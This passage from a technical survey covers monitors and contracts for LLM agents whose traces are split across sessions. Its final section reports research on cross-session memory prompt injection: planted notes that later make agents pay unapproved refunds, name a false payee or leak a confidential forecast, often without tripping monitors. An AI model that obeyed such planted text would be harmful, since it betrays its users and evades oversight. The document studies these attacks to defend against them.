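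Sun also proposes a formula for dividing responsibility along a chain. The agents' shares are supposed to add up to 1, but they add up to the first agent's α. For two subagents with α = 0.5 each, both shares are 0.25. The missing half presumably belongs to the parent, which the formula leaves out.

### Contracts kept with some probability

A language model may respond differently to the same task on different runs, so several proposals replace "always" with a probability. Bhardwaj's version has three parameters, p, δ and k, and applies to a session of fixed length:

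- With probability at least p, the agent satisfies all its hard constraints at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that the agent satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps.

Under the definition, the agent must meet every obligation by the end of the session, so the time for recovery can't extend past that point. If the confirmation were a soft constraint that the agent hadn't satisfied when Monday's session ended, that session would count as a failure even if the agent sent the message on Tuesday.

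Bhardwaj calculates the probability that a chain of agents succeeds by multiplying the probabilities that each agent keeps its contract and that each handoff works. For five agents at 0.95 each and four handoffs at 0.98 each, this gives 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71. The calculation assumes that, once a handoff has worked, the next agent's success doesn't depend on how the previous agent's run went. Bhardwaj expects this to hold for agents that run on separate instances of a model or on models from different providers.

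*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

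Adding up the probabilities of failure gives a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If m agents keep their contracts with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, the probability that all of them do is at least p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1), or 0 if that is negative. For twenty subagents with probability 0.99 each, the bound is 20 × 0.99 − 19 = 0.80. The table shows how much the true probability depends on whether the failures coincide.

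| How the twenty subagents fail | Probability that all keep their contracts |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same task | 0.80 |
| Independently | about 0.82 |
| Always all together | 0.99 |

The same calculation applies to twenty sessions of a single agent, so a contract that looks reliable for one session may be much less reliable over a lifetime trace. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of subagents grows. If each subagent meets its contract with probability 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing about all twenty doing so, whereas the probability would be about 0.36 if they were independent.

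When every agent in a chain has to succeed, fewer tasks go wrong if the agents' failures coincide. But when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, coinciding failures let more mistakes through. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 of every 100 improper refunds. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same refund about once in 100. With a 90% overlap, both would miss between 9 and 10. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* warned that multiplying the agents' individual probabilities is too optimistic for a chain when they share a model, but Bhardwaj and colleagues show that it underestimates the chain's reliability if failures tend to coincide. The same calculation is too optimistic about backups and reviewers.

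Measuring how often agents succeed together can strengthen the guarantee. For a chain of four stages, the guaranteed success rate was 0.25 using data on single stages and pairs, and 0.41 after adding data on groups of three. The method assumes that tasks are drawn independently from the same mix, and the guarantee no longer holds if the tasks, the models or the arrangement of agents changes.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use conditional probabilities for successive safety checks on a single agent. The probability that every check succeeds is the first check's success rate, times the second's success rate given that the first succeeded, and so on. This holds even if the checks aren't independent, and it suggests testing the notifying subagent on real task messages from the parent instead of on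 clean examples. The paper leaves open how to extend the method to several agents and how to estimate these rates from runs that influence one another.

### Why a language model would keep a contract

This reasoning depends on the subagent meeting its contract. Engineers can sometimes prove from a conventional program's code that it meets its contract, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, and writing the contract into the prompt doesn't provide one. In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, even though a program checked the contract at every step. One objection to contracts for agents is therefore that a model meets them only if something outside it enforces them.

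The objection is largely right, but it doesn't make the theory useless. The component that meets the contract can be the model together with a gate, a program that checks the model's tool calls before they run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes such a gate and proves that the contract holds at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever calls the agent requests. The proof is by induction over tool calls. Each call starts in a state that obeys the contract, and the gate admits the call only if the contract will hold throughout it.

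The proof assumes that the gate's models cover every state the system can reach, including states caused by outside actions. If an employee can refund the same order by hand, the models have to allow for that. Restricting who can change the order makes this assumption easier to justify.

A gate can only refuse calls. It can enforce R3 and the $100 limit by blocking a payment, but it can't make a model send the confirmation R2 requires. The harness would have to send that message itself or alert someone who can.

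## Specifications and documentation: how existing tools draw the boundary

A gate or monitor can apply a rule only to events that count as part of the trace, and each tool's developers decide which events count. Research on agent safety often takes this decision for granted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. It defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and interprets rules on that sequence with LTLf. Earlier events appear only as a history that the agent receives as input. Under this definition, Monday's approval is part of Tuesday's input, not part of the trace that a checker reads.

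Four recent monitors handle the boundary differently:

- ContrAgent is the framework that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026. It checks contracts written in LTLf.
- AgentLTL is a language for rules about tool calls, with a score for how well a run follows them. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe it in *AgentLTL*.
- Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*.
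- FORGE uses rules in Datalog, a database query language, and a graph of which events may have influenced which. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

All four can stop a tool call before it runs.

### Where the trace starts and ends

ContrAgent treats each session as a complete trace, and all verdicts become final when the session ends. Xiao and colleagues don't define what ends a session, so that depends on the harness.

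An AgentLTL trace is the list of tool calls in one run, each stored with its arguments, result and position. A run usually ends when the agent gives its answer, but the monitor can also end it. Elkoussy and Perez tested a setting called soft-block, which terminates a run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four of their seven models, because a terminated agent can't recover from its mistake. Ending the run also prevents the agent from meeting any obligation it was about to meet.

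In Agent-C, the trace is empty when the model receives its first prompt, and it ends when the model replies with text instead of a tool call. Agent-C then adds one of two end events, End_safe or End_error. This is awkward for conversations because, taken literally, the trace ends as soon as the agent asks a customer which order they mean, and the formal rules contain no step for the customer's reply. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to the agent, so their program presumably keeps the trace from one message to the next. Otherwise, a rule such as "identify the customer before reading an order" would require the agent to identify the customer again after every message.

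FORGE records each user message as depending on the last message the user saw, so the chain of events continues through the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues describe this as a convention rather than a causal claim, since the agent's reply doesn't mechanically produce the user's next message. FORGE doesn't need an end event, because it compares a proposed action only with what came before it.

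### Obligations that are still open

R2 (every refund is later confirmed) is the rule most sensitive to these differences, because Monday's session ends with an unconfirmed refund.

ContrAgent gives each contract one of three values. "Fail" means the agent has permanently broken its guarantee, and "idle" means its surroundings have permanently broken the assumption. Otherwise the contract is "active", even if the agent hasn't met an obligation yet. R2 is therefore active after Monday's refund. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of the missing confirmation, and the contract fails if none comes. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the assumption held, the final check of a safety property finds a violation only when one had already become certain during the session. This result doesn't cover R2, which isn't a safety property.

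A developer can avoid the wait by requiring the response as the agent's next action. ContrAgent then rejects any other action until the agent complies. ContrAgent can also measure the time since an earlier event, although time isn't part of its formal model. But it evaluates its tests only when an event occurs, so it would miss a 24-hour deadline that passes after the session has closed.

AgentLTL checks each proposed call against the rules that it can already decide and leaves the others until the run is over. It then computes a compliance score:

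score = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the shop gives R1 (no refund before approval), R2 and R3 (at most one refund) equal weight. Monday's session violates only R2, Tuesday's violates only R1, and the joined trace violates only R3. All three score 2/3, so the score alone doesn't show that joining the sessions removed two false alarms and revealed a double payment. AgentLTL also reports a separate result for each rule, which does show the change. Elkoussy and Perez also use the score as a training reward, so a misplaced boundary could penalise an agent for correctly finishing Monday's work.

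Agent-C applies a more lenient check during the session. Before each call, it checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that obeys the rules. A refund passes because a confirmation can still follow. When the model gives its final reply, Agent-C adds End_safe to the trace and checks again. If the confirmation is missing, it writes End_error instead and ends the session without passing on the model's reply. Unlike ContrAgent, it doesn't give the agent a second chance. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run ending in End_safe obeys the rules, but this guarantee doesn't cover a run with an open obligation.

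FORGE has no operators for the future, so it can't state R2 as an obligation. It can, however, block a later action until the agent has met the obligation. Palumbo and colleagues do this for a coding agent in VS Code Copilot Chat. The agent may not push code to a shared repository until a security scan has passed for every recent edit. A scan counts for an edit only if the scan came after the edit and depends on it, so scanning first and editing later doesn't help. The same pattern gives the shop a version of R2 for a single order:

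```
Confirmed(r)   :- Refund(r), Confirmation(c), DependsOn(c, r).
Unconfirmed(r) :- Refund(r), not Confirmed(r).
Deny(a)        :- CloseOrder(a), Unconfirmed(r).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first line counts a refund as confirmed if some confirmation depends on it, and the last line stops the agent from closing the order while any refund is unconfirmed. The rule produces no verdict on Monday because the agent never tries to close the order, so an agent that stops after the refund violates nothing. Such a gate works best when the agent must take a particular action to finish its job, such as pushing code.

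The coding policy has a second rule that makes the agent act earlier. It blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines have accumulated without a passing scan. A shop could block new refunds while three earlier ones are unconfirmed. That would limit the backlog without a clock, though a single forgotten refund could still stay unconfirmed forever.

### Counts and facts from outside the trace

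For R3, a monitor needs Monday's count on Tuesday. ContrAgent keeps its counters per session, so the harness has to load Monday's values. AgentLTL calculates its counts from the trace of one run.

AgentLTL's "block-and-warn" setting rejects a violating call with a warning but allows the call if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. This improved compliance for five of the seven models, and agents rarely repeated a rejected call. However, the setting can't guarantee a payment limit, because an agent can exceed the limit by making the same call again.

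Agent-C can check facts that are missing from its trace, because its rules can read a tool's current state through functions that the tool's developers supply. In one example by Kamath and colleagues, a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, and a function checks the shop's records to see whether the proposed method matches. The shop could add a function that reports whether an order has already been refunded. Agent-C would then block Tuesday's second payment even though its trace contained nothing from Monday. If the records include approvals, the same method removes R1's false alarm.

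This is probably the simplest solution for many business rules, because the shop's database already outlives the session. But the database must contain the fact in question, and it is less likely to record that "the customer received a clear explanation" than that "the shop paid $60". Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the state while Agent-C is using it. Two overlapping sessions can break this assumption if both look up the order before either pays.

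A check can also go wrong because a fact enters the session without a tool call. One AgentLTL rule requires every name, number or file path in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool result, to catch made-up answers. Suppose Tuesday's answer mentions an approval number from Monday's notes. If the agent read the notes through a tool, the number passes. If the harness put the notes directly into the prompt, the rule raises a false alarm.

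In FORGE's graph, the history of a proposed action is its backward slice, meaning every earlier event that may have influenced it. This suits R1, because an approval that couldn't have influenced the refund is no evidence that the agent waited for it. It doesn't suit R3, because a limit on the total has to count all refunds of the order, whether or not they influenced one another. If two subagents each refund order 17 at the same time, neither refund is in the other's slice. FORGE waits until its rule engine has received the whole slice before it decides on an action, but it doesn't wait for unrelated events, so both refunds could pass.

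The graph does help with compaction. FORGE records each model response as depending on all the messages the model received. If FORGE observes the model call that produces the summary, the summary should remain connected to the messages it replaces, and an approval that has dropped out of the working context is still in the graph.

### How other agents appear

The formal definitions in AgentLTL and Agent-C each describe one model with a set of tools. A subagent can therefore appear in the trace only as a tool call with a result. This is the opaque placement, under which R2 fails when the subagent sends the confirmation.

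ContrAgent counts other agents' actions as part of the environment. It can test how deep a delegation chain goes and whether one agent reads data another has written. The shop must then decide where the notifying subagent's confirmation belongs in the parent's contract. If the contract assumes the subagent will send it, a missing confirmation makes the contract idle, and the report attributes the problem to the environment. If the parent guarantees the confirmation, the parent fails, even when the subagent caused the problem. The second choice seems better for R2, since the shop wants somebody to be responsible for telling the customer. Xiao and colleagues leave to future work the methods for decomposing contracts across several agents.

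FORGE includes several agents in one graph, but its policies can still prevent a permission from carrying across an agent's boundary. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. One agent repeatedly delegates to another that queries the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Each delegation starts a new session, and the policy requires a new approval for each session. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. In 15 trials with it, FORGE blocked 40 such queries, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 30 trials gave the correct answer. The extra requests raised the mean time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

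This policy is deliberately strict about earlier approvals. If the shop adopted it, Monday's approval would have expired, so the R1 failure in Tuesday's session would be a real violation.

Shared memory is harder to follow than delegation. In OpenClaw, one agent can serve several people through different messaging channels, with separate transcripts but a common memory. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, health details from a private conversation surface when a manager asks about scheduling. They replaced the agent with four agents that share no files and communicate through a single tool, which FORGE checks. This removes the hidden path through shared memory instead of tracing it. It also loses some of the convenience of shared memory, since only four of the twelve possible directions of communication between the agents are open.

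### What subagents inherit and resumed sessions restore

The model's history and the monitor's trace can start at different points. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent development kit, a subagent starts without its parent's conversation. The parent passes on what the subagent needs in the prompt that starts it. If that prompt omits the approval, the subagent's model has no record of it, although a monitor that follows the parent does.

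Resuming a session can produce the reverse situation. It restores the conversation, so the model's context on Tuesday includes the approval for Monday's refund. If the monitor starts with an empty trace instead of its stored state, it blocks a refund that appears permitted from the conversation, and the agent may make several failed attempts before it asks for a second approval.

The kit restores the conversation but not the files, so a resumed agent may rely on a description of a file that somebody has since changed. Forking has a similar effect, because the two branches have separate conversations but work on the same files. A monitor for the rule against editing a closed file therefore has to track the file rather than the conversation.

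### Traces, spans and conversation identifiers

Many developers don't run this kind of monitor but do collect records for debugging. The most widely shared vocabulary for these records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, an identifier and sometimes a parent span. A trace in OpenTelemetry is a tree of spans that share a trace identifier, and it often covers only one request to a system. Monday's and Tuesday's work would then be two OpenTelemetry traces, even if a single session contained both.

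OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard operations for agents. "Invoke agent" covers one run of an agent, and "execute tool" covers one tool call. If a harness follows these conventions and nests its spans, Tuesday's work could look like this:

| Span | Parent |
|---|---|
| invoke assistant | none |
| execute refund | invoke assistant |
| invoke notifier | invoke assistant |
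| execute send confirmation | invoke notifier |

The tree keeps the subagent's confirmation and shows which agent sent it. It can also represent two subagents running at overlapping times, which nested words can't. To get a sequence of events from the tree, a checker has to choose between start and end times. For R1, the approval should end before the refund starts, because the refund isn't approved while the approval request is still running.

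The conventions provide a conversation identifier to connect several traces, and give "session" and "thread" as other names for a conversation. The harness should record the identifier when it is available. Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing such records, requires the identifier on every span for its agent view, which uses it to group all traces and spans of the same conversation. Monday's and Tuesday's traces are grouped together if the shop keeps one identifier for the order's whole conversation, but if Tuesday's new session gets a new identifier, they are separated at the same boundary that caused the errors.

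The conventions also define an identifier that shows a monitor which agent acted. Two runs of the same notifying subagent may share this identifier, so a monitor needs the span identifiers to tell the runs apart. Recording the chat history is optional, so a monitor looking for evidence of the customer's consent may find only that a conversation took place.

NVIDIA Dynamo, a system for serving language models, separates the roles more clearly. It has one identifier for the session and another for the trajectory, which is one agent's line of work. A parent identifier links a subagent's trajectory to the one that started it. A monitor could check R2 on all the trajectories in a session, and check "the notifying subagent never pays a refund" on a single trajectory. The monitor can still join the two days only if the session identifier persists until Tuesday.

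OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are still changing. A history by the database company Greptime (2026) lists five versions, from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows and separated remote agent invocations from those within the same program. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of August 21. The conventions still had the status "Development". A checker should therefore store the version with each record, or a renamed field could look like a missing event.

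### Choosing what counts as one case

A conversation identifier helps only if a conversation is the right unit for the rule. Analysts in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, call the choice of unit the case notion. They might choose the order, the customer or the session as the case, but in a traditional log every event belongs to exactly one case. The choice is difficult for refunds because one event can concern several of these at once.

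Suppose a customer has two orders, 17 and 18. On Monday the assistant gets approval for order 17 and refunds it. On Tuesday it refunds order 18 without approval, and the notifying subagent sends one message confirming both refunds. The shop's rules apply to each order separately, so the correct result is one violation of R1, on order 18.

| Grouping key | Resulting traces | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
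| Order | 17: approve, refund, confirm; 18: refund, confirm | fails for 18 | holds | holds |
| Session | Monday: approve, refund; Tuesday: refund, confirm | fails on Tuesday | false alarm | holds |
| Customer | approve, refund, refund, confirm | missed violation | holds | false alarm |
| Agent | assistant: approve, refund, refund; notifier: confirm | missed violation | false alarm | false alarm |

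Grouping by session finds the violation of R1 only by luck, because it would report the same failure even if the shop had approved order 18 on Monday. Grouping by agent gives the wrong verdict on all three rules, although "all events of one agent" sounds like a natural definition of a trace.

Even the correct key can duplicate events. The confirmation concerns two orders, so it appears in both traces. This is harmless for R2, but anyone who adds up messages across orders will count it twice. The error is more serious with money. If one payment of $80 covers both orders and the log copies the full amount into each, the customer seems to have received $160. Researchers in process mining call this duplication convergence. They call the opposite problem divergence, in which a broad key joins unrelated events, as when the approval for order 17 seems to cover order 18. Events that lack the chosen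 key, such as a confirmation that mentions no order number, are missing from every trace.

Object-centric event logs avoid forcing one key on every event. They store each event once and list all the objects it concerns:

| Event | Session | Agent | Customer | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | Monday | assistant | C | 17 |
| refund | Monday | assistant | C | 17 |
| refund | Tuesday | assistant | C | 18 |
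| confirm | Tuesday | notifier | C | 17, 18 |

A checker can then build a different trace for each rule. It groups events by order for R1, R2 and R3, by customer for a limit on the number of messages, and by session for a rule that customers must identify themselves in each session. It counts the confirmation once when adding up a customer's messages. Someone still has to supply the links, and because a list of objects doesn't divide an amount between them, the shop would have to record separately how much of the $80 belonged to each order.

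Some monitors compare objects inside the rule instead. In Agent-C, the shop can forbid two refunds with the same order number. Refunds for different orders then no longer cause a false alarm, even in the same trace. AgentLTL can similarly apply a rule to each file or record in the trace.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote policies for two customer-service tests, and only one ties the user's confirmation to a specific action. The airline policy requires confirmation before a reservation is changed, but the confirmation can come from anywhere in the earlier conversation and needn't concern that reservation. A customer's agreement to change one flight could therefore authorize a change to another. The retail policy is stricter and accepts an earlier confirmation only if it matches the proposed action and belongs to the same order.

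Comparing order numbers can filter unrelated events out of a trace, but it can't restore missing ones, such as a refund. It is therefore safer to record events broadly, with every identifier that might matter, and group them when checking a rule. However, the shop then has to keep more customer data for longer.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows each definition's defaults. A developer can change some of them, for example by loading ContrAgent's counters from an earlier session.

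| Tool | Start of the trace | End of the trace | Open obligation at the end | Counts | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | start of a session | end of the session | reminder, then failure | per session | environment |
| AgentLTL | first tool call of a run | answer or forced stop | lowers the score | per run | tool calls |
| Agent-C | first prompt | text reply instead of a tool call | error event | from the trace or tool state | tool calls |
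| FORGE | opening message of a session | no end event needed | can't be stated, but can block a later action | from the event graph | events in the same graph |
| OpenTelemetry | first span, without a parent | no end event for the conversation | records only, no verdict | left to the reader of the record | nested invocation spans |

Documentation can't show whether a deployment follows these definitions. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* gives an example from Drupal, a system for managing websites. Drupal's software marked related calls with its own tags instead of the standard conversation identifier, so each program that displayed the records had to reconstruct the groups itself. One newer tag was identical for a parent and its subagents, but no existing program read it. The records contained the grouping information, but a monitor that looked only for the standard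 field would have missed it.

Written rules can go unchecked in the same way. Both of the customer-service policies that Palumbo and colleagues used allow only one tool call at a time. Without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that used tools and 20.6% of the retail ones. The shares were almost the same with FORGE, because its rules didn't cover this requirement, and the benchmark didn't score it either. Someone who read only the policy could wrongly assume that the calls in the recorded runs always happened one after another.

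## Experiments: what memory carries into a later session

Most of the tools just described start a new trace with each session or run. If an agent stores something on Monday that leads it to take a harmful action on Tuesday, the action appears only in Tuesday's trace, without its cause. Security researchers have recreated this situation, mostly using prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text in a document, web page or message so that the model treats it as an instruction. The usual test has two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the planted text and may store something from it. The researchers then delete the conversation, keep the memory, and give the agent an ordinary task in a new session.

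### From a stored note to a changed action

Xie and colleagues call this attack cross-session stored prompt injection. In their formal model, the stored information that reaches the prompt at a given step is p = Access(P), where P is the persistent state, meaning everything that survives a session. Once the planted text has entered the first session, the attack needs three more stages:

1. Writing: the agent or its harness saves something derived from the text, possibly only a paraphrase.
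2. Incorporation: the saved information enters the prompt of a later session.
3. Activation: it changes the agent's answer or tool calls in the way the attacker wanted.

Xie and colleagues built 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran each case three times with each of five models on an agent similar to OpenClaw. They detected writing to memory by comparing the stored state before and after the first session, and incorporation by tracing which stored items entered the prompt. They detected activation by checking the answer and tool calls against conditions set for each task, using a language model as judge where no exact check was possible.

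Each stage's rate counts only the attempts that passed the stage before it. If N attempts lead to N_W writes, N_I incorporations and N_A activations, the end-to-end rate is

N_A/N = (N_W/N) × (N_I/N_W) × (N_A/N_I).

| | Writing | Incorporation | Activation | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and areas | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.1, shopping | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
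| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shopping | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

(The three averages in the first row multiply to about 43%, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages.)

The rows for GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B show why the stages need separate measurements. Their end-to-end rates are fairly close, but GLM-5.1 usually didn't store the planted information, but when it did, it acted on that information every time it was retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B stored nearly everything and ignored most of it later. A filter on memory writes would therefore have much more to block for Llama-3.1-8B, while GLM-5.1 has more need of a check on which actions stored information can trigger. The stages also fail for different reasons. Across the tests, 71.3% of failed writes were explicit refusals, while in 79.4% of failed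 incorporations the agent never searched its memory.

There is also a statistical reason to test retrieval and use separately. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted memory only 15 times in tests aimed at tool use, too few to measure what happens afterwards. They therefore ran separate tests with equally large samples for every model. Such tests can make a cautious model look worse than it is, since it may respond badly to memories that it would rarely have stored. The paper also gives combined rates, which ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% in tests of conversational behaviour where a separate program managed the memory.

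That separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep, so Monday's tool calls may not include a write, and Tuesday's may not include a read. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, information in places that the harness always loads reached the later prompt every time, while information that the agent had to retrieve reached it about half the time. A monitor of tool calls therefore can't observe the most reliable route.

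Success also depended on what the attacker wanted to change. Attempts to plant facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues attribute these differences to how much each kind of change has to override. An agent can accept a new fact as background knowledge, but a planted preference competes with the criteria it already has for the task. Results also varied widely between models. Attacks on actions succeeded in 92.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shopping cases and in none of GPT-5 mini's travel cases.

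The 35.5% figure for actions may understate the risk to R1 (no refund before approval). The refund rules concern actions, but a planted fact, such as a false note that an order has been approved, could lead the agent to pay a refund without any instruction to do so.

Xie and colleagues also tested four programs that scan text for prompt injection. The best one detected 14.8% of attacks in the first session and 36.2% in the second. The second figure covers only cases in which the stored information had reached the prompt. They attribute the low detection rates to defences that treat each interaction in isolation. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the scanners had the planted text in the first session and still missed most of it. A scanner with access to both sessions might do better, but they didn't test one.

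### Harm inside a successful task

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 288 cases to test whether such attacks make the agent's work go wrong in ways a company might notice. In one case, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, but an imported note contains an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The agent stores the instruction as a standing rule. In a later session, the note is gone and the user asks for a routine summary. The agent writes a complete one that lists Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

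They ran the cases three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each later session, a judge assessed whether the agent followed the planted rule, whether it completed the user's task, and whether its work showed anomalies such as loops or contradictions. When the planted rule came from outside content and the agent had stored it, the agent followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination of agent and model. **In 55.71% of these cases on average, the agent followed the planted rule, completed the task and showed no anomaly.** That is roughly four in five of the cases in which it followed the rule, so an alarm based on failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss most of the cases in which a planted rule took effect.

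The judge counted a task as "completed" if it met every requirement other than the correctness of the attacked value, so a summary with the wrong recipient could still count. In the expense case, a stricter check could catch the wrong recipient within the second session by comparing the summary with the record. This would prevent the error but wouldn't explain where Harbor Clearing came from. Joining sessions is most useful when the correct value isn't available in the later session.

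The 55.71% covers only cases in which the agent stored the rule, so it is also not an overall success rate. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got one follow-up if it hadn't stored the rule. The later session could inherit other files as well as memory, so the main test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

A smaller experiment on planted text in web page images does better on both points. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 saw each page once, and only its memory passed to the next session. In that session, it made the attacker's choice in 96 of 240 cases after an image with planted text and in 6 of 240 after a clean one. Six of the 96 followed sessions in which the researchers had found no stored rule, so some of the attacker's choices may have come from information they missed in memory.

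The effect can also persist through unrelated sessions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted four between the planted text and the test. The share of cases in which Claude Code followed the planted rule fell only from 35% to 30% with GPT-5, and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A monitor that examined each session alongside only the one before it would miss the link between the planted text and the later behavior.

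### A rule that holds in each session

A case from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, shows the missed violation in its simplest form. On day 1, an agent takes in a document containing a confidential revenue forecast and stores the forecast in memory. On day 4, the user asks for an operations report. The agent retrieves the note and puts the forecast in the report. Suppose the company forbids the agent to write a report after it has read the forecast:

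G(forecast → G ¬report).

| Trace | Tool calls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 alone | forecast, store | holds |
| Day 4 alone | retrieve, report | holds |
| Joined | forecast, store, retrieve, report | fails |

The rule has the same form as the ban on editing a file after closing it. Joining the sessions exposes the violation, but it would also forbid a day-4 report about office furniture. The company more likely wants to keep the forecast's contents out of reports:

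G(report → ¬from_forecast),

where "from_forecast" is true of a report that uses information from the forecast. Day 1 satisfies this rule because it contains no report. On day 4, the tool calls contain a note with no recorded origin, so a monitor has no reason to mark the report as "from_forecast", and the rule appears to hold again. **The missing link is the memory entry that the agent wrote on day 1 and read on day 4.**

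NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built, saves this link. When the agent stores information, NeuroTaint saves a label with it that identifies its source, and it also saves a graph of the events so far. When a later session retrieves the entry, NeuroTaint restores the label. Retrieval alone raises no alarm, because the agent may never use the note. The check comes when the agent takes a sensitive action, such as writing a report or sending an email:

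- NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the action, using exact markers, shared wording and similarity of meaning.
- If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained something neutral. This can reveal a note that influenced the decision without appearing in the result.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. In 30 of them, information passed between sessions or agents, and NeuroTaint found 28. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels within a run, found 5. Of the 200 scenarios without such a flow, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16, including all 14 in which the output merely resembled the source's topic. Someone should therefore review its findings before treating them as violations, especially when an agent works on one subject all day. NeuroTaint audits the log after the run, so it could explain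 the leaked forecast but not stop the report.

One saved label may not be enough. In Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, an agent's work is a sequence of sessions τ₁, …, τ_T, and the memory after session t is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t),

where U is whatever the memory system does to update its contents. The agent thus carries a state across every boundary, much as a monitor should.

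Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which planted information can return. In persistence, a later session retrieves the original entry. In propagation, it retrieves a new or rewritten entry that has since picked up the information. Suppose the agent writes the forecast into the day-4 report and then stores a summary of that report. A session on day 9 could use the summary without retrieving the day-1 entry, so the label has to pass to the new entry too. Their benchmark tests five memory systems over sequences of up to 60 sessions, and all five were susceptible.

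Labels on memory entries also don't cover every way one session can affect a later one. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, describes tool registrations and event handlers that can stay active after a session ends, even in systems without a memory module.

### Approvals that lose their source

All of this can happen without an attacker. Memory systems often turn a conversation into short notes, a step called consolidation, and the notes may leave out who made a statement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that the user lives in Seattle. The agent is allowed to update the user's profile if the user said this, but not if it came from a third party's report, and the note can be identical in both cases.

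They call this authority collapse. Let Π(ℓ) be the uses that a source with label ℓ permits, and Π̂(m) the uses that the stored note m seems to permit. The note has gained authority if it seems to permit a use that its source doesn't (Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ)).

The same thing can happen to a refund approval. On Monday, an agent might write the note "refund approved" because the shop's approval service approved the refund, or because a customer's email claimed that it had. The note alone doesn't show which happened, so a monitor for R1 will miss some violations if it accepts such notes and raise false alarms if it rejects them.

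Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations from 50 originals. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it directly in only one. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with each of seven models. Most of the instructions imitate existing memory products, but the test didn't run the products themselves. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note presented a claim as more authoritative than it was in the conversation. The remaining combination couldn't make this error because it stored none of the claims that the user hadn't stated directly.

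On average, the memory systems left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, while 17.8% gained authority and 8.2% kept their limits, so "48 of 49" doesn't mean that nearly every note was faulty. But among the claims the systems did store, more than two thirds gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to store the claim, 55.8% of unauthorised claims gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the source reduced this to 9.9%.

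They then gave the stored claims directly to agents and measured how often an agent acted on them.

| What the agent receives | Acts although the source doesn't permit it | Acts when the user authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

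When the note contained only the claim, agents acted about equally often whether or not they were allowed to, as one would expect if the note no longer showed whether they had permission. Naming the source in words helped much less than adding a separate label.

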